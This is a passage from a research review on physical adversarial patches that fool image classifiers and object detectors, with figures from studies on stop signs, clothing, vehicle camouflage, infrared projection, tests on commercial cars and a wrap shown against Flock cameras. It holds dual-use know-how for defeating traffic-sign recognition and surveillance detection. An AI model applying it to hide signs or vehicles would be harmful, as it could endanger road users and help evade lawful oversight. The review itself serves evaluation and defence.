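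Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared how much different transformations used in expectation over transformation (EOT) help a patch work from new viewpoints. They reconstructed real scenes in 3D from photographs, attached a fixed patch to an object and rendered the scene from many camera positions. The patches in this comparison were designed to make image classifiers return a chosen wrong label. Patches computed without EOT almost never worked away from the original view. Geometric transformations (perspective, rotation, shifts and changes of size) produced most of the improvement, while training with only blur, noise and compression left success close to zero.

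The smoothness and printability terms barely changed the range of distances and angles at which a patch worked. This result is informative for smoothness but less so for printability, because the comparison used rendered patches, and a renderer can show colours that a printer cannot.

### The dispute over moving cameras

In 2017 it was not clear that a printed pattern could fool a detector in a moving car at all. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that changes in distance and angle would defeat such attacks. They altered images of stop signs with three standard methods so that the YOLO detector would miss them, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances:

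| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative version of the same method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, an older optimisation method | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres the attacks had practically no effect. Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely got the altered signs wrong. In one run it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest. They argued that a car could make the right decision by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

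The data support a narrower claim than the one in the title. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs, leaving few detections for an attack to prevent, and at 0.5 metres the iterative method more than halved the detection rate. None of the three methods optimised the pattern for more than one view. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack was inefficient because it changed all of YOLO's outputs, including box coordinates, when only the stop-sign score mattered.

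One of their own results suggests that an attack can work better from farther away. They computed a second set of patterns on a traffic-sign classifier and tested the prints on YOLO. With the fast gradient sign method, the detection rate relative to unaltered signs was 70% at 0.5 metres and 23% at 1.5 metres. These patterns were coarser, which probably made them easier for the camera to pick up from a distance.

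The paper left open whether an example could be made to work under most viewing conditions. Three of its four authors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, revised their answer within months. Their *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported patterns that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO across video sequences, and physical objects that also fooled them, although the changes had to be large.

*ShapeShifter* followed in 2018 with a more detailed test. Chen and colleagues had full access to a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. They changed only the red part of a stop sign and left the white lettering intact so that people could still read it. They designed one pattern to make the detector label the sign "person", another to make it choose "sports ball", and a third to cause any error.

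Indoors, the researchers photographed each printed sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The detector's top label was "person" in 13 of the 15 photographs of the first sign (87%) and "sports ball" in 6 of the 15 of the second (40%). All three patterns failed at 60 degrees, which the optimisation had not simulated. Fainter versions fooled the detector much less often, and the faint "person" pattern worked in 2 of 15 photographs.

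Chen and colleagues then drove towards the signs in a car park at 5 to 15 mph, starting about 200 feet away. An ordinary stop sign stood next to the altered one, and the detector found it in every frame. For the altered signs, the detector's output was:

| Pattern | Frames | Target label | Another wrong label | Nothing | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 190 | 0 | 214 | 1 |
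| "Sports ball" | 445 | 161 | 0 | 284 | 0 |
| Any error | 367 | – | 6 ("bird") | 361 | 0 |

A majority vote over frames would not have detected the stop sign in any of these drives. A single success rate would be ambiguous because the "person" pattern produced its target label in 47% of frames but kept the detector from reporting a stop sign in all but one.

The ordinary sign was not an ideal control, because it was a purchased metal sign and the altered ones were prints. Lu and colleagues had noticed that YOLO detected printed signs later than real ones even without an attack. But printing probably explains little of the result, because indoors the detector recognised a print with the faint "person" pattern from 40 feet with a confidence of 0.95.

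The patterns were also conspicuous and mostly specific to one model. Chen and colleagues ran the indoor photographs through seven other detectors. With the pattern designed to cause any error, six of them found a stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found one in 12. With the "person" pattern, the number of photographs in which they still found the sign ranged from 1 to 15, depending on the detector.

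Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the attacks they tested, but their broader reassurance was outdated within a year. An attacker who knows the detector and is willing to use a visible pattern can make the detector fail for most of a slow approach.

### From signs to people and vehicles

People are harder to hide from a detector than stop signs because they differ in build, clothing and posture, while stop signs are flat, rigid and much alike. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, used a printed patch that a person holds in front of the body to escape the YOLOv2 detector. They optimized the patch to lower the detector's objectness score and included the smoothness and printability terms in the loss. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, printed patterns on posters and clothing and tested them against several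 detectors. Unlike a board, clothing folds and stretches as the wearer moves, which makes the attack harder.

Vehicle camouflage covers a curved surface, which a flat pattern pasted into a photograph simulates poorly, so attackers use a differentiable renderer. This program draws a 3D model as an image and computes how each point on the surface affects each pixel. Attackers can then compute the gradient of the detector's loss with respect to the paintwork. Hull and colleagues trace a series of such attacks, from one that covered an Audi model in a driving simulator (2022) to one that also modelled changing environmental conditions (2024). Covering a whole car is expensive, and one of the later methods has a "sticker mode" that changes only a small area, such as a door.

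### Patch size and realistic rendering

Physical tests like the one in the car park involve a handful of signs. *REAP*, by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, is a much larger test built from 14,651 real traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. A program renders digital patches onto the signs, matching each sign's perspective and lighting.

The lighting model has two numbers per sign, one for contrast (α) and one for brightness (β):

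relit patch = α · P + β

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a white stripe's value falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and a black stripe's rises from 0.0 to 0.1. This halves the difference between them, which weakens the pattern. Hingun and colleagues chose their rendering method by comparing rendered patches with photographs of real ones on 44 signs.

They gave the attacker full access to the detector and five images per type of sign, from which the attacker computed one patch for all signs of that type. The table gives the share of signs that three detectors then missed or mislabelled:

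| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

On a stop sign 36 inches wide, the smallest patch covers about 9% of the surface and the largest pair of patches about 37%. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks are less effective than researchers had believed. That conclusion fits the small patch, which added 11 to 18 percentage points to the error rate, but not the large pair, which they describe as about the size used in earlier physical studies. The high success rates in those studies may have been roughly right for patches of that size.

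A simpler version of the benchmark, REAP-S, sorts the signs into 11 types by shape and size. Here the large patches fooled the detectors on 82% to 86% of the signs they otherwise recognised. The attacker had 50 images per type, which may partly explain the higher rates.

Hingun and colleagues also repeated the REAP-S test using the method of many earlier papers, pasting a clean drawing of a sign onto a photograph. Against Faster R-CNN, the small patch succeeded on 73.1% of the drawn signs but only 39.2% of the real ones. The large pair succeeded on 99.6% and 82.0%, respectively. The gap is widest for small patches, which are also the easiest for an attacker to pass off as ordinary stickers.

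Lighting accounted for much of the difference. When Hingun and colleagues switched off the lighting model in *REAP*, the success rate rose by 23 points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Geometry mattered less in these tests, which changed how a finished patch is displayed. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang found geometry to be the most important part of EOT, but they changed the views for which the attacker optimises the patch. The two papers' results on optimisation are consistent, since the attackers in *REAP* gained nothing from adding random colour changes and noise at that stage.

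### Distance, and the effect of a plain square

A patch also covers part of the object, and this alone can lower a detector's confidence. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with plain white and black squares. They tested a YOLOv5 detector running on a QCar, a small research vehicle, with the car and the stop sign stationary and 0.30 to 0.90 metres apart.

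The "naturalistic" patches come from an image generator that produces pictures of, for example, a peacock or a dog. The attacker adjusts the generator's input instead of individual pixels, so the patch keeps some resemblance to a natural picture. Each figure below is the change in the detector's confidence that it sees a stop sign, for the largest patches, averaged over 15 seconds and three positions on the sign:

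| Distance | Confidence without patch | White square | Black square | Peacock patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.779 | −0.270 | −0.232 | −0.359 |
| 0.38 m | 0.711 | −0.243 | −0.264 | −0.293 |
| 0.45 m | 0.851 | −0.132 | −0.079 | −0.035 |
| 0.60 m | 0.786 | −0.060 | −0.146 | −0.092 |
| 0.90 m | 0.899 | −0.088 | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| Mean of the five | | −0.159 | −0.148 | −0.158 |

On average, the optimised peacock patch was no better than a white square. It was clearly stronger at 0.30 metres, but the white square was stronger at 0.90 metres. The dog and bear patches did slightly better than the peacock overall, with means of −0.166 and −0.182.

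Patch size also mattered. At 0.30 metres, the small peacock patch lowered confidence by 0.178, half as much as the large one did, and from 0.38 metres onwards it had almost no effect.

D'Urso and colleagues report confidence instead of a success rate, so it is uncertain how often the detector would have missed the sign. With a threshold of 0.5, the large peacock patch would on average have hidden the sign at the two shortest distances, and either plain square would have done so at 0.38 metres. From 0.45 metres on, every average confidence stays well above that threshold. The researchers suggest that such drops in confidence could significantly affect a vehicle's navigation, but the car never had to brake in these tests.

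### Infrared patterns and daylight

Many camera sensors record near-infrared light, which people cannot see. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, by Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (NDSS security conference, 2026), describes a way to use this light to put a pattern on a traffic sign without leaving a visible mark. The attacker shines infrared light onto the sign through a patterned film, and the lit areas change colour in the camera's image. The attack only works on cameras without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues say that many modern vehicles lack one, partly because filters make cameras less sensitive in the dark.

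The attack used expectation over transformation (EOT), with transformation limits based on road conditions, including perspective changes of up to 35 degrees, small errors in aligning the pattern, and motion blur. The search requires the model's scores but not its gradients.

Ambient light takes the place of distance as the main obstacle, because sunlight drowns out the infrared. The table gives simulated success rates. The first two columns are hiding attacks on detectors, and the last is an attempt to make a classifier read a stop sign as a particular speed limit:

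| Light on the sign | Hiding, YOLOv8 | Hiding, Faster R-CNN | Stop sign to speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 76.4% |
| 2,000 lux | 100% | 100% | 69.2% |
| 3,000 lux | 99.2% | 98.5% | 57.2% |
| 4,000 lux | 95.4% | 91.9% | 15.1% |
| 5,000 lux | 84.5% | 56.3% | 1.3% |

Zimmer and colleagues made ten patterns per scenario and ran the physical tests at around 1,000 lux, indoors and in a car park. With the camera 7 or 8 metres from the sign, all ten patterns hid it from each of three lateral positions. At 9 metres, the number that worked fell from ten to eight to seven as the camera moved sideways away from the sign. With the camera in a moving car, the hiding attack succeeded in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and 85.7% at 30 km/h.

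These results are strong for a dim setting, but full daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux, far beyond both the physical tests and the simulation. The simulation may somewhat underestimate the attack, which did better on real infrared photographs than on simulated ones. Still, the steep decline above 3,000 lux makes it doubtful that the attack would work on a sunny day with the same equipment.

### One patch from many angles

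Yuan and Zhang call the set of conditions under which a fixed patch works its "operational envelope". To check their 3D reconstructions, they printed patches for seven objects, including three traffic signs and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs per scene on average. They then rendered the same views in *AdvScene*, and again with the older method of warping a flat patch and pasting it into the image. The target was an image classifier, and success meant that it returned the attacker's chosen label:

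| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
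| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The overall rate of 45.3% is a poor estimate of the rate under almost all of these conditions, and it depends on the mix of camera angles. If half of the close-up photographs were taken from nearly head-on and half from beyond 45 degrees, the same patches would score about 31%. If nine in ten were taken from nearly head-on, the patches would score 56%.

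Averages can also make a test method look more accurate than it is. The flat overlay is only 6.5 points off overall, but for close views beyond 45 degrees it predicts success in 60% of cases, while the real patch almost never worked. *AdvScene* is off by 0.7 points overall, which Yuan and Zhang express as 99.3% consistency. However, it overestimates success by about 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres, and errors in the other direction help cancel this out in the average. They therefore rely on it mainly for near and medium distances.

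Between 1 and 3 metres, the patches worked best at angles beyond 45 degrees, so steeper angles did not always weaken the attack. Yuan and Zhang do not explain this. It may come from differences between the objects, since each row of results combines several scenes.

The results for detectors come only from rendered scenes. The measure was attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it, so a sign too small to detect anyway does not count in the attacker's favour. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR were vulnerable from different views, even with the same scenes and camera movements. In driving scenes, the gain fell off faster than around single objects and depended on which way the camera moved. A roadside sign stands to one side of the camera's path, so moving the camera one way turns the sign further from view, while moving it the same distance the other way may not.

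## Attacks on detectors whose internals are hidden, and tests on commercial products

Carmakers and camera companies rarely publish the detectors inside their products, so an attacker usually has to develop the attack on a substitute model and transfer it, or query the product repeatedly. Researchers have made both methods work in the laboratory, but few have tried them on products. The largest test on products tried three published attacks on four cars, and 28 of the 30 combinations of attack pattern and car had no effect.

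### Transfer from substitute models

A pattern transfers from one detector to another when it disrupts a feature that both rely on. For example, two models trained on similar photographs may both depend on the red edge of a stop sign, so a pattern that breaks up that edge could mislead both. A pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one model will probably fail on the other.

Attacks vary greatly in how well they work on models other than the one they were computed on. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that hide traffic signs with printed stickers: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019, short for "Seeing isn't Believing") and FTE (2022, short for "Fooling the Eyes"). For stop signs, they computed each pattern on the YOLO version used in the original work, printed it and filmed it outdoors from up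 to 30 metres away. They then ran the same kind of test on six other detectors: YOLOv8, the transformer models YOLOS and DETR, two versions of Faster R-CNN, and Mask R-CNN.

| Attack | Original paper, own model | Original paper, other models | Retest, own model | Retest, six other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 18.9% | 56.8% | 42.6% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 46.1% | 87.1% | 38.9% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 89.8% | 47.5% | 35.7% |

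In the retest, SIB lost 48 percentage points when transferred to other detectors, while RP2 lost 14 and FTE 12. In the original papers, however, RP2 lost the most (45 points) and FTE the least (9). A transfer rate therefore depends on the target models, distances and prints used in the test as well as on the attack, and it is not safe to assume that it holds under other conditions.

The gap between FTE's results in two tests is especially hard to explain. When Wang and colleagues used the original model and distances, their version succeeded 98.7% of the time, almost exactly the published rate. In the retest, it hid the sign in fewer than half of the frames overall and in only 3.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

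An attacker can also optimise one pattern against several substitutes at once, so that it cannot rely on the peculiarities of any single model. The difficulty is that the models may call for opposite changes. Suppose a pattern has only two adjustable numbers. The best direction of change against detector A is (3, 1), and against detector B it is (−2, 1). Adding them gives (1, 2). The progress that a small step makes against a detector is the product of the step with that detector's own direction:

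against A: 1 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 5

against B: 1 · (−2) + 2 · 1 = 0

The combined step works against A and does nothing against B. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, measure this conflict with the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

S(A, B) = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖)

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions), and in the example it is about −0.71. The usual remedy is orthogonal projection, which removes the part of each direction that works against the other. Here A's direction becomes (1, 2) and B's becomes (−0.5, 1.5). Their sum, (0.5, 3.5), makes progress of 5 against A and 2.5 against B.

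Liu and colleagues build on this idea to design camouflage for a vehicle in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their method also realigns the conflicting parts of the gradients, which earlier methods discarded, losing what they argue is useful information. The loss is designed to lower the detectors' final scores and to flatten the features inside the networks so that the vehicle stands out less. Attacking only the scores tends to overfit the pattern to the chosen models, while attacking only the features gives the attack no clear goal.

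The choice of substitute models also matters. A second model adds little if its gradients are nearly the same as the first model's, but if they differ too much, they conflict severely. When Liu and colleagues replaced the YOLO models in an earlier multi-model method with a more varied set of detectors, its attacks transferred worse than those of another method that used only one model. They report that their own camouflage transfers better than earlier designs, both in simulation and in physical tests. This makes it a stronger candidate for a product test, but the models an attacker can download may still share few weaknesses with the product's model.

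### Searching with repeated queries

A query attack uses the target detector's outputs to guide changes to an image. In a typical search, the attacker brightens or darkens a small rectangle of the image and sends the altered image to the detector. If the pedestrian's score falls from 0.94 to 0.90, the attacker keeps the change. If the next change raises the score to 0.92, the attacker undoes it and tries another. The search takes many queries, though it works without gradients.

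Such a search is harder against a detector than against a classifier, because when the attacker suppresses one box, a slightly worse one can replace it. The *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* of Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) addresses this by changing whole rectangles around an object, several at a time. It needs only the boxes and top scores that the detector returns. The 2025 causal attack of Navaratnarajah and colleagues also reduces the search, but does so by first finding the pixels on which a detection depends.

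A product may not return any scores. A car's dashboard either shows a sign or shows nothing, so the attacker could not see that a new pattern had lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.90. Each query also requires a drive past a printed sign. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to test 14 signs with three drives each, or about three minutes per drive. At that pace, NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries, which is for classifiers, would mean up to about 50 hours of driving, and the attacker would have to print a new sign for every change of pattern.

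An attacker who extracts the detector from the device can run the search on a computer as fast as the model allows, and the attack is then no longer black-box. Extracting the detector from a car may be hard. Wang and colleagues say that there is no generally effective way to reverse-engineer commercial sign-recognition systems, which is why they tested transfer attacks.

### Three published attacks on four cars

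Before that study, there had been little testing on real cars. The paper that introduced FTE had tested it on one unnamed vehicle model, and a 2024 study had tested an appearing attack on one Tesla model. Both had tried each attack only once.

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars with traffic-sign recognition, a driver-assistance function that reads signs through a windscreen camera and shows them on the display. The four cars came from a list of five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper labels the cars C1 to C4 and does not identify the model of each.

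The researchers tested stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They ran three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. They placed the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each car started about 50 metres away, too far to detect an ordinary sign, and approached at 5 mph, the speed limit there.

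An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the driver the correct sign at the right time. A stop sign had to be displayed before the car passed it, and a speed limit as the car passed, because these cars show a new limit only when they are about halfway past the sign.

| Car | Sign | Ordinary sign displayed | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 3 of 3 drives | 0 of 6 |
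| C2 | Stop | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, each in all three drives, and both hid the stop sign from C2. One was RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was SIB computed on YOLOv5. When the researchers swapped the substitutes, both attacks failed on C2. FTE, the only one of the three attacks with an earlier success on a commercial car, failed in every combination.

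Wang and colleagues compare the overall rate of 6.67% with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The comparison overstates the difference between research models and products, because the original papers mostly average over video frames, whereas the car test counts whole drives. An attack that hides a sign in half of the frames can fail on every drive.

The small number of drives also limits what one can conclude about any single combination. An attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, so "0 of 3" does not rule out a fairly dangerous pattern. It is much less likely that all 28 unsuccessful combinations failed by chance, so the general finding that these attacks rarely transfer to these cars is more secure than the result for any one combination.

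It is less certain how many other cars the results apply to. Wang and colleagues estimate that the results cover at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. But that figure counts all the sales of five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four brands. Cars of the same brand may use different cameras or software.

The test also does not show that products are safer than research models. C2's stop-sign function was more vulnerable to the two successful patterns than expected from the original transfer rates (18.9% for RP2 and 46.1% for SIB). Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have adjusted the function to avoid false alarms, or that it may run an older design, but they could not check this. They reported the results to the manufacturer.

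### Sign memory

The researchers also found that three of the four cars keep detected signs in memory. With the car parked, they showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot where it had stood. In every trial, even after a minute, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did. C2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the spot, and all three cars displayed the speed limit after passing it.

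Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object in memory for at most three seconds after losing it, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took.

Memory makes hiding harder, because the car needs to recognise the sign only once on the way. It makes an appearing attack easier for the same reason, since one false detection is enough. Suppose the approach gives the car m separate chances to detect and store a sign, and the attack succeeds at chance j with probability f_j. Then:

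chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach = f_1 · f_2 · … · f_m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f_1) · (1 − f_2) · … · (1 − f_m)

If an attack has five independent chances during an approach and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack works in 3% of approaches because it must succeed every time, and an appearing attack works in 97% because one success is enough. A test that averages over frames would rate both at 50%.

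The researchers applied this model to their outdoor recordings of stop signs. RP2 hid the sign from the detector it was designed against in 56.8% of frames, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was only 6.6%. The rate fell from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. SIB held up better because it was not very weak at any distance. Its lowest rate was 56.6% of frames, between 5 and 10 metres, where RP2 hid the sign in only 10%.

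SIB also has an appearing version, and which version does better depends on the measure. On SIB's own model, the hiding version was about three times as successful as the appearing one when counted by frames, but the appearing version was more successful when counted by approaches (87.6% against 45.1%). Its lead by approaches was larger on the six other detectors (64.2% against 12.4%).

Memory also makes refinements to appearing attacks less useful. One published design nests a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. Adding this design to RP2 raised the success rate from under 70% of frames to over 80%. But the estimated success rate per approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already produced at least one false detection in almost every approach.

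These estimates depend on how long a car must see a sign before storing it, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The experiments show only that one second is enough. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. If storing takes one second, the car has about two chances to store the sign, and an attack that succeeds 95% of the time at each would hide the sign in roughly 90% of approaches. If a single frame of 0.05 seconds is enough, the car has about 45 chances and the figure falls to 10%. Wang and colleagues averaged over this whole range of storage times and over speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

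The formula also treats the chances as independent. Neighbouring frames look similar, so a pattern that works in one will often work in the next. If so, the formula underestimates hiding attacks and overestimates appearing attacks, particularly when it divides the approach into many short steps.

Averages over models may also obscure differences between them. RP2 and FTE had higher estimated rates per approach on the six other detectors (14.5% and 11.0%) than on their own models (6.6% and 5.2%), even though they hid the sign from the six in fewer frames. Probably one or two of the six missed the sign for most of the approach, while the others detected it clearly at some point. That would resemble the result on the cars, where a pattern worked either every time or never.

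Only one of the cars, C1, has no such memory, so the test cannot separate the effect of memory from differences between the detectors. Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major factor in protecting the cars, but the results do not fit this well. None of the six patterns hid the stop sign from C1, and the only car they fooled has a memory. The success rule may explain part of this, since even a brief display of the stop sign could count against the attacker on C1.

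The slow approach probably also made it harder to avoid detection. Covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a pattern had a 90% chance of avoiding detection in each second, it would remain undetected for the whole approach about one time in ten at 5 mph and about two times in three at 30 mph. Some of the patterns that failed on the roof might therefore do better on a road, though motion blur and a moving camera would make them less effective.

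The study tested only hiding attacks on the cars, not appearing or mislabelling attacks. If the model of memory is right, appearing attacks may be the greater danger to these cars. To make a car display the wrong speed limit, a mislabelling attack would have to work at long range if the car keeps the first sign it stores, or in the last few metres if later readings replace the stored one.

### The patterned Toyota at Def Con

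A demonstration in Las Vegas in August 2026 drew much more attention than the car study, though far less evidence from it has been published. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, runs a project called noRecognition that generates patterns meant to stop surveillance software from detecting people and vehicles. On 7 August, during the Def Con security conference, he tested one of these patterns on a 2009 Toyota Yaris, which drove past a camera made by Flock. TechSpot reports that he worked with Donut Media, a car channel that planned to release a video of the test.

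Flock's cameras read number plates, and Auto.cz's *Jde zmást dopravní kamery legálně* explains that they can also identify a vehicle by its make, model, damage or stickers. The newsletter post *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* reports that there are nearly 100,000 of these cameras in more than 6,000 American communities.

According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." But Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* attributes the result to the project itself and notes that the camera's alert logs are unpublished. Outsiders know that a patterned car took part in a public demonstration, but they have only the project's account of what the software did.

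The press coverage mentions no independent test and carries no response from Flock.

Swearingen also says he can now produce patterns on demand that stop some of the most common plate readers and surveillance cameras from detecting whatever the pattern covers (Cybercrime Magazine, 2026). The project lists 31.7 million trials against eleven targets, including Flock plate readers, Axon body cameras, and a detector taken from a camera that had been in use.

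Assodigitale reports that those trials took place on a computer, with both the printing and the filming simulated, and that the project had full access to the models' weights. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program changes the pattern and tries again whenever a detector recognises it. The procedure resembles a query attack, but access to the weights makes these white-box results. They do not show that a pattern computed on one model transfers to a camera whose software the attacker has never seen.

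The published scores are also lower than a viewer of the demonstration might expect. The best pattern against the detector from the real camera escaped detection in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%), and the project reports 90% against YOLOv5. It has not shown that any single pattern works against all eleven targets. In one example, a person's confidence score is 0.89 in an ordinary T-shirt and falls below the threshold of 0.25 in a patterned garment.

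A rate of 61.7% means less for a camera that sees the same car several times. If the 240 cases were separate frames and the car's chance of escaping detection in each were independent, it would escape five frames in a row only 9% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so the true figure could be considerably higher. A per-image score therefore cannot replace a test of whether the camera raises an alert.

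The demonstration may still have worked, and the claim may still be true. A pattern that covers most of a car gives an attacker far more area than a sticker on a sign, and the project says it had a real camera's detector to work with. Such a wrap could quite plausibly defeat a camera sometimes, but how often, and on which cameras, is unknown.

Swearingen also sells the patterns. Auto.cz reported that his Kickstarter campaign had raised almost $80,000 against a $5,000 goal. According to Fast Company Middle East, the project keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. This makes sense for customers who want to avoid detection, but it prevents other researchers from checking the best results.

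### What a product test has to control

The most basic control is an unaltered object in the same place. In the car study, all the systems displayed the ordinary signs on every drive, so the two successes against C2 were clear departures from normal behaviour. The equivalent control for the Yaris would be how often the same camera fails to log the same car without the wrap. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, the town of Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. A wrong reading is not the same as an empty log, but it shows that one failure by such a camera may have nothing to do with the pattern.

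A second object should carry an unoptimised pattern of the same size and contrast. D'Urso and colleagues found that plain white squares lowered a detector's confidence about as much as some computed patches did. Wang and colleagues used 14 signs, two ordinary and twelve adversarial, but none with a plain sticker. Their unsuccessful patterns partly fill this gap, because C2 could still read a stop sign with those stickers on it, although the stickers may have covered different parts of the sign. For a wrapped car, a good comparison would be the same pattern cut into tiles and shuffled, which keeps its colours and most of its contrast but destroys the computed arrangement.

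The test also needs enough runs. If an attack fails in all three of three drives, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails in all 30 of 30 drives, the upper limit is about 10%. Wang and colleagues decided against 30 drives per pattern because the drives would have taken at least ten hours for each car, and the light would have changed during that time. Testers could reduce this problem by alternating altered and unaltered signs, so that the changing light affects both equally.

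Testers should judge success by the product's final output over the whole encounter, such as the sign on the display or the entry in the camera's log. For a camera, they should publish the complete log for the period, with timestamps that can be matched to an independent video. They should also set the number of passes in advance and report every pass, since a video of one successful pass doesn't show the attempts before it.

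Other sources of information can hide an attack's effect. A car with a stored map might display a stop sign that its camera missed. Wang and colleagues largely ruled this out by using temporary signs on a roof, where no map would show them. On a public road, a tester would need to check whether the system uses map data. Tests of a plate reader should record separately whether it detected the vehicle, read the plate and raised an alert, because a wrap might affect only one of these.

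The test record should include speed, distance, light, viewing angle, and the device's model and software version. A manufacturer can retrain a detector on new patterns and release an update, and old results then no longer describe the product. Keeping a pattern secret may delay such retraining, but it need not prevent an independent test. Swearingen could give a laboratory a sealed set of wraps, some computed and some shuffled, without saying which are which, and the laboratory could publish the logs but not the patterns.

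## Whether tracking and extra sensors correct a fooled detector

Most success rates for attacks on detectors are calculated per image or frame. A car's camera may deliver 30 frames a second, and many self-driving cars also carry sensors that measure distance directly. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the car may still detect the pedestrian in the next frame or with another sensor, so one wrong detection might never affect braking.

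The objection that tracking and extra sensors correct a fooled detector holds up fairly well for attacks that researchers designed for single images. In one set of simulations, three well-known attacks never made a car run a stop sign. The objection is much weaker for attackers who account for the tracker and the braking distance, or who attack several sensors together.

### How a tracker bridges missed detections

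Multi-object tracking links the detections of each object across frames into a track, which records the object's position and speed. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual design. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, first predicts where each tracked box will be in the next frame. The tracker then pairs the predicted boxes with the detected ones that overlap them most, measured by IoU. Finally, the filter corrects its prediction:

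new position = predicted position + K · (detected position − predicted position)

K lies between 0 and 1, and a larger K gives more weight to new detections. Suppose a pedestrian's box is at x = 400 and moves 3 pixels to the right per frame. The filter predicts 403. If the detector reports 405 and K is 0.5, the new position is 404, and the filter also raises its speed estimate slightly.

Two thresholds control when tracks begin and end. The tracker creates a track only after it has detected an object in H consecutive frames, which filters out brief false detections. It deletes a track after R consecutive frames without a match, and until then it keeps moving the box along the predicted path. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of H = 6 and R = 60 for a camera running at 30 frames per second. With these settings, the pedestrian would stay in the tracker's output through 59 missed frames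 and disappear at the 60th, after two seconds. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 27 metres in that time.

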